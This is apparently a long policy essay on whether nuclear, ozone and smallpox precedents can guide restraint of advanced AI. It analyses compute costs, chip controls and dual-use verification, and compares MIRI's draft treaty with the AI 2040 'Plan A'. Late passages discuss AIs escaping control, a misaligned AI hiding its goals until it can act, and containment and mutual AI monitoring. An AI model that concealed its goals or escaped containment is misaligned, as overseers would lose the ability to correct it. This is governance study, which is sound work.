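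The formula leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. It assumes that everyone has the latest algorithms, which the leading companies increasingly keep to themselves. It also treats the gains from *distillation* as free. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which somebody has to build first. A plan that prevented the larger model would therefore remove those gains too.

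Chip prices also depend on demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April 2026 that the rent for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, had risen 40 percent. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported the opposite trend. Most of these omissions make training harder to afford than the formula implies. The largest one has the opposite effect, because anyone who obtains a finished model pays nothing for its training.

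### How quickly finished models spread

The most capable models are closed, meaning the developer runs them on its own computers and can monitor or ban users. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. That estimate may be too low, because *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare their models for.

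Open models' lag behind the frontier in hacking seems to have shrunk since 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate October estimate of six to seven months.

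Frontier AI abilities soon reach home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models tend to do better on tests than in real use. National leads are also short. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 and never by more than 14, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb.

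### Cheaper uranium, cheaper refrigerants and smallpox

Enriching uranium also takes far less electricity than it once did. Gaseous diffusion plants, the kind the MAUD Committee recommended in 1941, used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each unit of separative work. Modern centrifuges use about 50. By the IAEA's measure, one bomb's worth of uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and producing it takes about 5,400 units. Spread over a year, that is a steady 1.5 megawatts for gaseous diffusion but only about 30 kilowatts for centrifuges, roughly what 25 American homes use.

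The nonproliferation regime survived this fiftyfold saving partly because the saving took about thirty years to arrive, which gave governments time to add export controls. Electricity is also only one of the costs, and centrifuges are hard to build, as Libya found. At the current rates Epoch AI reports, AI training would become fifty times cheaper in about 17 months, and copying a model takes no engineering skill.

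Nuclear inspectors have another advantage, because physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb. Designers have learned to use less since Hiroshima, but they will always need kilograms of it, so safeguards thresholds can stay the same for decades. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous AI. Governments that adopted a compute limit, as some draft agreements propose, would have to lower it every year to keep the same capability out of reach. Like nuclear restraint, the limit would have no natural end date, because the knowledge does not expire.

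In the ozone case, falling costs helped the treaty because the safe substitutes got cheaper. A company's gain from cheating is roughly the price of the substitute minus the price of the banned chemical. Once that difference was small and factories had switched, few companies apart from the Chinese foam makers had a reason to switch back. So the treaty was most needed for about a decade in rich countries and two decades in poor ones.

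With AI, the dangerous product gets cheaper. Falling costs would also improve the models a treaty still allowed, so a government that banned the most powerful AI could offer its citizens better models every year. That would reduce the temptation to cheat, but only until the permitted models became dangerous themselves.

Almost nobody gained by keeping smallpox, and no company sold it. The main exception was the Soviet biological weapons programme, which produced the virus in quantity. Because nobody was trying to start new outbreaks, health workers had to contain each one only until its last patient recovered. AI models earn their developers billions of dollars, so a plan to restrain AI would face constant pressure. Falling costs also mean that destroying the last official samples of smallpox might no longer keep people from obtaining the virus. In 2016 Canadian scientists rebuilt horsepox,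 a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000.

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is very dangerous, requires large resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to acquire, Vermeer points to the rules for genetic engineering. If costs keep falling and AI keeps spreading at current rates, a capability that suited nuclear-style controls when it first appeared might no longer suit them within a few years.

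### Do the leaders stay ahead?

Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies benefit from the same efficiency gains. They distinguish an *access effect*, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, which gives everyone more performance for the same money. A company that spends a hundred times as much as its rivals will therefore usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Governments can concentrate their oversight on a few such companies, at least for a time.

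In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to greater training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold among the top models. Over the same period, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50.

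The formula above also gives the length of a leader's advantage. If a leader spends k times as much as a follower whose budget stays the same, the follower reaches the leader's present level after ln(k) / ln(a × h) years. For k = 100 and Epoch AI's current rates, that is about 20 months. However, the follower's delay would lengthen by five to six months every year, because the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

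A lead is useful if the leader's better model can protect people from weaker ones, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues accept that this may fail in fields that favour the attacker, such as biotechnology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the gap between actors from the total capability available to them, and notes that the gap can shrink while the total grows. If a fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, somebody else having a better model doesn't help much.

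The leaders' advantage also offers little support for any plan that halts progress at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues explain that leaders lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did when programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. An agreement to stop building more capable AI would create such a ceiling. The leaders would stop advancing while the cost of catching up kept falling, so the agreement would also have to restrain a number of followers that grew each year.

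### Chips as a chokepoint

Followers still need chips, and few companies can supply them. This makes chips a *chokepoint*, a scarce input that gives whoever controls it control over a whole technology. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia received at least 80 percent of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia designs its chips but relies mainly on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to control centrifuge parts. The largest data centres would also be hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that one in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

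Better software weakens this control by reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model. Epoch AI lists a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training GPT-5 in 100 days would take roughly 19,000 of them. If better software cut the computation needed threefold each year, about 700 would be enough after three years. If it cut it tenfold each year, 19 would be enough, and they would fit in three ordinary servers. Inspectors could watch every large data centre in the world and still miss them. Controls on new chips would not help much either, because buyers had already bought about four million chips of the H100 family by the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's spending and price figures.

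Distributed training makes small sites more useful. The chips in a training run normally sit close together because they exchange results after every step. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes, so the connections between sites can be much slower. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters this way, on chips spread across three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-5. Spreading the work out defeats a search for large buildings, but it does not reduce the number of chips needed, so counting chips as they leave the factory still works.

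Computation that a model uses after training is harder to control. Developers now get better answers by letting a model work longer on each question, and a limit on training compute would not prevent this improvement. Epoch AI reports that the first models to work this way did as well on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with about ten times more compute.

Running millions of copies of a model would still take a great many chips, but a single attack may need very few. AISI had models attack a simulated company network, and they generally got further with more computation. A long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got equally far. It cost $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of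 test performance falls by five to ten times a year. Restricting chips is therefore a good way to control the training of new frontier models and their use in large numbers, but a poor way to stop individuals from misusing a model that is already public.

### Holding on until something better is ready

Defenders of restraint can accept all this and reply that restraint only has to last until something better is ready, such as stronger defences or a reliable way to control very capable AI. The ozone treaty worked like this, because governments could plan around DuPont's estimate that substitutes would take five years.

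Overseers of AI would need to estimate how long the restraint will hold and how long the replacement will take. In the table, the first estimate runs from 1.6 to 6.3 years across Epoch AI's range for software progress, and a leak of the weights could cut that to almost nothing. Overseers could lengthen the period by protecting weights from theft, keeping the most dangerous models closed and slowing research on algorithms, which would move the world towards the table's top row.

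How long defenders need depends on the danger. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but even that may be too slow. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users received the update. Nobody has a credible estimate of how long it will take to learn to control AI far more capable than people. Until someone does, a temporary restraint on AI would have to be as open-ended as nuclear restraint, and the cost of evading it would fall much faster.

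## What does AI's dual-use character do to the precedents?

Even if the cost of training AI never fell, governments would have trouble restricting AI because so many people want it. Smallpox took no money to spread, but almost no one defended it. A *dual-use* technology serves beneficial and dangerous ends with the same materials, equipment or knowledge, so any restriction on it takes something from people who have done no harm, and they will object. Dual use also helps governments cheat, since one that is secretly building a weapon can say it is making medicine.

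### Two dimensions of dual use

Nearly every weapon has a related civilian technology, but governments have managed to limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of arms control by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, attributes part of this difference to two properties of the technology.

The first is *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It is low when the two versions look alike, when they are developed in the same way and kept in the same places, or when one can quickly be converted into the other. The second is *integration*, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors must look closely to catch a cheat when distinguishability is low, and they will learn a great deal about other things in the process if integration is high.

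Governments can let inspectors examine a technology closely if it is isolated from everything else they want to hide. They can do without close inspection if the military version is easy to recognise. Under the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, they could count a rival's warships without sending anyone aboard. But when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and it is also deeply integrated with other things a government wants to hide, inspections thorough enough to catch cheating reveal too much for the government to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

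Satellites moved into the dead zone during the Cold War. Governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without providing for inspections, because American intelligence agencies were confident that they could tell a scientific satellite from a bomb. By the late 1970s, armies and companies both relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, but the talks failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that the necessary inspections might disclose too much.

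Long-range missiles and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, and an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed because it required inspections of both. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets on open launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Both governments had put their missiles underground to protect them from attack, not to help arms control.

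The two scholars scored 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biological weapons led to a treaty, the 1972 convention, which has no inspectors. This is suggestive, but the scholars did the scoring themselves and already knew how the negotiations had ended. The chemical industry also fits their argument poorly. They score chemical and modern biological technology identically, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, a minor role in most armed forces and a major role in the economy. Yet governments agreed in 1993 to intrusive inspections for chemical weapons, with limits to protect companies' trade secrets, so a bad score makes agreement harder but evidently does not rule it out.

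### Placing the four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe scored nuclear technology and discussed AI, but they did not cover CFCs or the smallpox virus itself. CFCs were never weapons, so including them means asking a slightly broader question, whether an inspector can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one.

| | Telling forbidden from permitted use | Place in the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Hard inside a laboratory, but only two laboratories may hold it | Almost none |
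| CFCs | Rarely necessary, because governments banned nearly all uses | Large, until substitutes arrived |
| Nuclear material | Hard without inspections | Small, mainly electricity |
| AI | Very hard | Large and growing |

Vaccine makers used a milder relative of the smallpox virus, so health officials could eliminate the disease without giving up the vaccine. The virus may still have a dual use in research, so governments keep arguing about whether to destroy the last samples. But destroying them would affect only a few scientists.

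CFCs were used in refrigerators, foam and electronics factories all over the world. Governments banned them regardless of purpose, so they didn't have to separate good uses from bad. Leaks from the main use they exempted, as a raw material for other chemicals, are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the technology is isolated from conventional forces, so an inspector who counts fuel rods learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but according to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials did not mention any risk to their armed forces.

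AI has both problems. More than a billion people use it, for purposes ranging from homework to medical research. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The hardware is also hard to classify. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes a single cluster of chips that might serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector looking for one forbidden project on such a cluster could learn something about all the other work done there.

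During the acute risk period, inspectors would need to tell safe AI systems from unsafe ones, rather than military from civilian ones. An AI that escaped its developers' control would be just as dangerous if they had built it to run a call centre as if they had built it for an army. Even developers can't yet reliably tell which systems are safe.

### Could anything replace general AI?

To phase out general AI as they did CFCs, governments would need a substitute that did the same useful work without the danger. The obvious candidate is *narrow AI*, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Brookings' *The myth of the monolith* gives AlphaFold and GraphCast as examples. AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold and GraphCast forecasts the weather, and neither could plan an escape from its developers.

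Narrow systems are also easier to check because they have a limited task, known data and measurable results. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, recommends them wherever they are suitable. But it acknowledges that they often are not, because the training data do not exist, the task is too new or a specialized system would cost too much.

Users seem to be moving towards more general tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools that let AI systems act on other software, and found that use is concentrating on general-purpose ones such as web browsers. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency poses an obvious risk, but a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware. By contrast, Edwards (2025), in *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper*, reported predictions of a shift to compact,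 specialised agents. But those predictions are mainly about cost, and governments would find it harder to monitor models on laptops than in data centres.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which many specialised systems would work together to provide the benefits people expect from AGI. If this worked, the combined system might also have much of the breadth that makes AGI worrying. The makers of CFC substitutes did not face this difficulty, because the chlorine that destroyed ozone was not what made CFCs useful. General AI's ability to handle unfamiliar tasks is both what customers pay for and a large part of the danger.

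A narrow purpose doesn't remove dual use either. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed their drug-design software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Narrow systems might therefore reduce the risk of an AI escaping control but leave much of the risk that people will misuse it.

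The general AI that people already have may be a better substitute. Nobody depends on superintelligence, so a ban on building it, such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement, would not take away any product people now use. It would deny them future benefits, perhaps including cures for serious diseases. Overseers would have to count this loss as one of the plan's harms, and it is far harder to estimate than the price of a new refrigerant.

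### The case against nuclear models

Dual use is the main reason many scholars reject nuclear governance as a model for AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give three objections in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

They first point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and has few other important civilian uses, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. They accept that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but argue that a physics degree might too, and that governments do not regulate degrees as they do weapons.

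They also argue that AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers can keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, and Chinese firms may learn to make their own.

Their last objection is that AI has no threshold to defend comparable to a country's first nuclear weapon. Even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to stop countries from getting their first. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

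Horowitz and Kahn prefer to work through bodies that already set standards, such as drug regulators and the International Civil Aviation Organization. That is sensible for AI in a hospital or a cockpit. But they accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would create the threshold they say is missing, and they set this possibility aside as "ambiguous and unproven". Plans to end the acute risk period are about that possibility, so the third objection is much weaker against them than against a treaty covering all AI.

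The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that nonproliferation would be unrealistic and more authoritarian than the alternative Toner favors, which is to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads, an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it.

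Some critics would regulate what governments do with AI rather than the technology itself. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking, which did not require either country to give up its hackers. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest rules about behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, but they admit that other governments could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That delay might be tolerable for theft or propaganda, but such rules would be useless against a catastrophe that left nobody able to respond.

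### What the critics leave out

The political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found the same objections throughout the literature. Critics also mention that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the research, and that AI is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that such differences can make an analogy instructive, because it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Nuclear history also supplies concepts that scholars can adapt. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals refrain from racing to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's data centres.

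This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does little to help someone who cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that an AI treaty would work. That claim requires AI to share the features that made nuclear inspections acceptable, and one of the most important was nuclear technology's isolation from the rest of the economy. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case in enough depth, so the 43 probably lean towards scholars who already found the comparison useful.

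Klyman and Piliero object that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and AI has none. The historian Röhrlich replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line is. Governments negotiated it over many years and settled for controls that countries would accept, even where stricter ones were possible. The long argument over how far Iran may enrich uranium supports Röhrlich. If nuclear technology also came without a clear line, the lack of one for AI is less of an obstacle than it seems.

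Nuclear negotiators, however, had physical quantities to argue about, such as kilograms of plutonium and the percentage of uranium-235. The closest equivalent for AI is training compute. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to a drug company and an army alike, so inspectors would not have to work out what a model was for. That would ease the first of the two dual-use problems but not solve it, because someone outside a data centre can see the building but not the size of the calculation running inside.

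The second problem would remain. Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check for undeclared runs, monitors might want records of chips, network traffic and workloads. These records could also reveal how a company trains its models or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Governments would therefore restrict access. That would leave more doubt about cheating, and opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand more access.

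The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 ran into this difficulty because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley still defends monitoring training compute for now, because a very large run needs chips, power and coordination and can give warning before the model is finished. But training compute will not remain a reliable guide to what a model can do.

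In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe consider attempts to control AI itself hopeless. They instead want a "cartel" of leading countries and companies to make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it special chips or hidden digital marks. This applies the lesson of the missile silos, that governments can make a technology easier to distinguish. Their proposal could help with an arms race, but it would do nothing about a dangerous civilian model.

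### Agreement about the danger

People will give up something useful more readily if they agree it is dangerous. Nobody disputed that smallpox was harmful, and anyone could recognise a case. After August 1945 nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Several works in Hatz's review contrast that shared experience with the lack of consensus about AI.

Shared horror at Hiroshima did not quickly lead to international rules, though. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the bombing convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they could not prevent that spread. The Baruch Plan failed within eighteen months of the bombing, and governments took more than a decade to set up the IAEA.

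Experts still disagree about the main danger from AI. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long, uncertain period before AGI, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, so an overseer could not follow both his advice and Kreps's. James Fearon worries most that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

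Some influential people do want strong measures. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece that opposes a pause, reports that thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. It also cites the writer Sebastian Mallaby's call for an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These appeals are evidence that concern has spread inside the industry, but not that governments share it.

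The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent here, because governments signed it without proof of harm. But they could rely on laboratory chemistry and measurements of the air, whereas they have no agreed way to measure how close an AI is to escaping human control. Klyman and Piliero hope that governments will act on AI without first suffering a disaster like Hiroshima. If the first such disaster were a worldwide loss of human control, there would be no later chance to agree on rules.

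## Can a plan of this kind be written for AI?

Several such plans already exist, and a minister with no training in computer science could follow most of what they propose. The two most detailed call for agreements between governments. MIRI's plan would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades, while the plan from the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, would slow progress until about 2040. Two other plans rely on rivalry, one by trying to win the race and the other by threatening to sabotage whoever is ahead.

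### A treaty to halt progress

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan as a draft treaty with a commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI.

| Training compute | Rule | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips |
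|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Anyone may train freely | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run first | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the banned amount, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since nobody can recall the published ones, but a separate limit of 10²³ operations would stop anyone from improving them much by further training.

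The last column explains the draft's other main number, the 16-chip limit. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors could visit. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone who hid that few could do little with them. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. Finding every such group would be difficult. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite hard below 100.

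Better algorithms would let people do more with 16 chips each year, so the coalition would also ban research into more efficient training and chips, and into training across many small sites. Work on medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised systems could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the best models. Monitoring that many people seems manageable, but they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Unlike nuclear inspectors, AI inspectors would therefore have to track ideas as well as materials, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably.

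MIRI takes most of the treaty's parts from arms control. The cap on training follows a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the short-notice inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. For the research bans, the commentary cites a 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen came up with it. There is also a precedent for inspecting Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips but is not recognised by most governments. It accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

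The treaty would also be easy to correct. The head of its technical body could tighten the limits at once, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. This makes the treaty more like the Montreal Protocol than the NPT.

But the same two governments would have to agree before inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site, so at first either could block an inspection of itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion draft on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has a council of 15 countries decide by majority. That removes the veto, but the great powers would have to accept that others might outvote them. Under the MIRI version, a government with credible evidence of cheating could act alone. It would normally start with sanctions and could bomb the data centre as a last resort. The other members would promise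 in advance not to retaliate.

An overseer could find clear answers in the draft about the goal, the steps and why they should work. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the world would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They can offer much less on how to tell whether the plan is failing, because a well-hidden project might give no sign until it had succeeded. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not do much to advance AI research just by running. Once models can, inspectors will have to watch how people use permitted AIs as well as what they train, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how hard that would be.

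### Plan A: slowing down until 2040

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends badly. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The sequel, *AI 2040*, appeared on 9 July 2026 and presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. It is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions while every other country follows its own interests. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

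Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, explained its four principles in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

1. Buy time, by banning "intelligence explosions" in which AIs take over AI research and progress becomes too fast to follow.
2. Make research transparent, by requiring companies to publish how they train their models. Customers' conversations would stay private.
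3. Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
4. Keep progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses, the computing power added since it began can be destroyed.

To carry out the fourth principle, each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each country could destroy the other's centres without attacking the other's territory.

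In the story, the two governments reach their deal in the late 2020s. They raise a shared limit on AI ability in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade, when AIs are about as good as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. If they have solved it by about 2040, the world goes on to superintelligence. Otherwise, the pause continues.

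Kokotajlo's team expects the first verification equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. The social disruption would be far greater. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work, and the rest would live on a dividend from an economy that had been growing by as much as 85 percent a year. These figures are guesses, but overseers can use them to see what they would be approving even if everything went well.

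Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. Together these estimates give only a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe. A 15 percent risk is 50,000 times the risk at which Arthur Compton said he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb. Kokotajlo recommends the plan anyway because he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. Comparing the plan with the race makes sense if racing is the only alternative, but MIRI would reply that governments could stop altogether. Kokotajlo's team concedes that a longer shutdown, which it calls Plan S, might be better than Plan A.

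### How many hidden chips are too many?

Both plans depend on knowing where the chips are. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The largest data centres are too big to hide, and sales records should lead investigators to most of the other chips. Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent.

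*Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up by one of the authors, lists secret projects among the subjects on which the team disagreed most. In the discussion below it, a reader quotes the plan's estimate that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal. The middle figure, before allowing for the chance of discovery, is about 1.5 million H100s, as much as the giant data centre in Memphis. If the hidden chips could all work together at the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, they would reach its 10²⁴ limit in about 11 minutes.

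Plan A can accept a hidden stock of that size because it expects open projects to have far more computing power. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, quotes a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States alone in 2032, more than 3,000 times the hidden amount. Alexander reports the Plan A team's calculation that a secret project would need over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, and the team gives such a project less than a 10 percent chance of victory. Scher and colleagues argue that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The share matters more if the danger is that China gains a military advantage, but the absolute number matters more if the danger is that an AI escapes its developers' control.

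Recent experience with chips is discouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, despite American export controls. The central estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for less than half of that number. Smugglers falsify the sales records that Alexander wants investigators to follow. A deal would add inspectors and access to Chinese records, which export controls lack, but a government that meant to cheat would already have a stock of chips to hide.

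The prospects are better for watching chips at declared sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that if governments made a serious effort, they could within a few years verify what large data centres are doing. They would install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to run checks without exposing secrets. Plan A allows one to two years for similar technology. Until such technology is ready, MIRI's proposal would keep inspectors on site and switch off any chips they couldn't check.

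The plans also draw opposite lessons about secrecy from the Manhattan Project. MIRI would restrict dangerous research, while Plan A favours openness. One critic of Plan A argues that publishing everything will sooner or later give the world an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Plan A replies that it does try to slow work on algorithms, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The Manhattan Project's secrecy shut out Congress but not Soviet spies, which favours Plan A's approach. But someone who reads about a much more efficient algorithm may already own enough chips to use it.

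### Knowing when to go on

The smallpox campaign ended with two years of searching for cases and finding none. Neither AI plan has a test like that. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and the world had set up a closely monitored project to build one. They leave the details open. A record of success with weaker AIs might not carry over to stronger ones, and experts can agree and still be wrong, as the designers of Castle Bravo were about lithium.

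Plan A divides the decision into smaller steps. The first AIs to work on alignment might have bad goals, so their developers would keep them in sealed data centres, with outside connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from rival companies and countries would watch each other, and teams of people would keep trying to break the defences. An overseer could understand these precautions, and independent experts could test them before anyone relied on them.

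The later steps are much less clear. Kokotajlo points out that a clever AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to, so passing every test would prove very little. He thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve this problem. He thinks a billion expert AIs working at a hundred times human speed could plausibly do it in a few years, provided they were honest. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of that. People would also have to check the AIs' work, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised in *AGI Ruin*. Humans wrote Plan A and can read it, but its central step depends on research they have not seen.

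Deciding when it is safe to continue is therefore the least understood step in Plan A. This decision matters less at first under the MIRI treaty, because governments could keep waiting, though only as long as they were willing to.

### Keeping governments in the deal

Alexander thinks the greatest danger of going too slowly is that the agreement will collapse. He cites New START, which Russia suspended in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. These examples may be too gloomy, since the Montreal Protocol and the NPT have lasted for decades, but most members of those treaties had little to gain by leaving. Two rivals would have more reason to leave if each feared the other might win a decisive advantage, and the agreements he cites are closer to that situation.

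Tom Davidson, a researcher whose criticism the paper discusses, thinks Plan A would make a collapse worse. Companies would keep adding computing power while the rules limited its use, creating "dry tinder" that a government could turn to a race overnight. The fourth principle is supposed to prevent this by destroying the new chips. The paper also treats as a serious option a version of the plan that would mainly restrict computing power, which would leave fewer chips to destroy.

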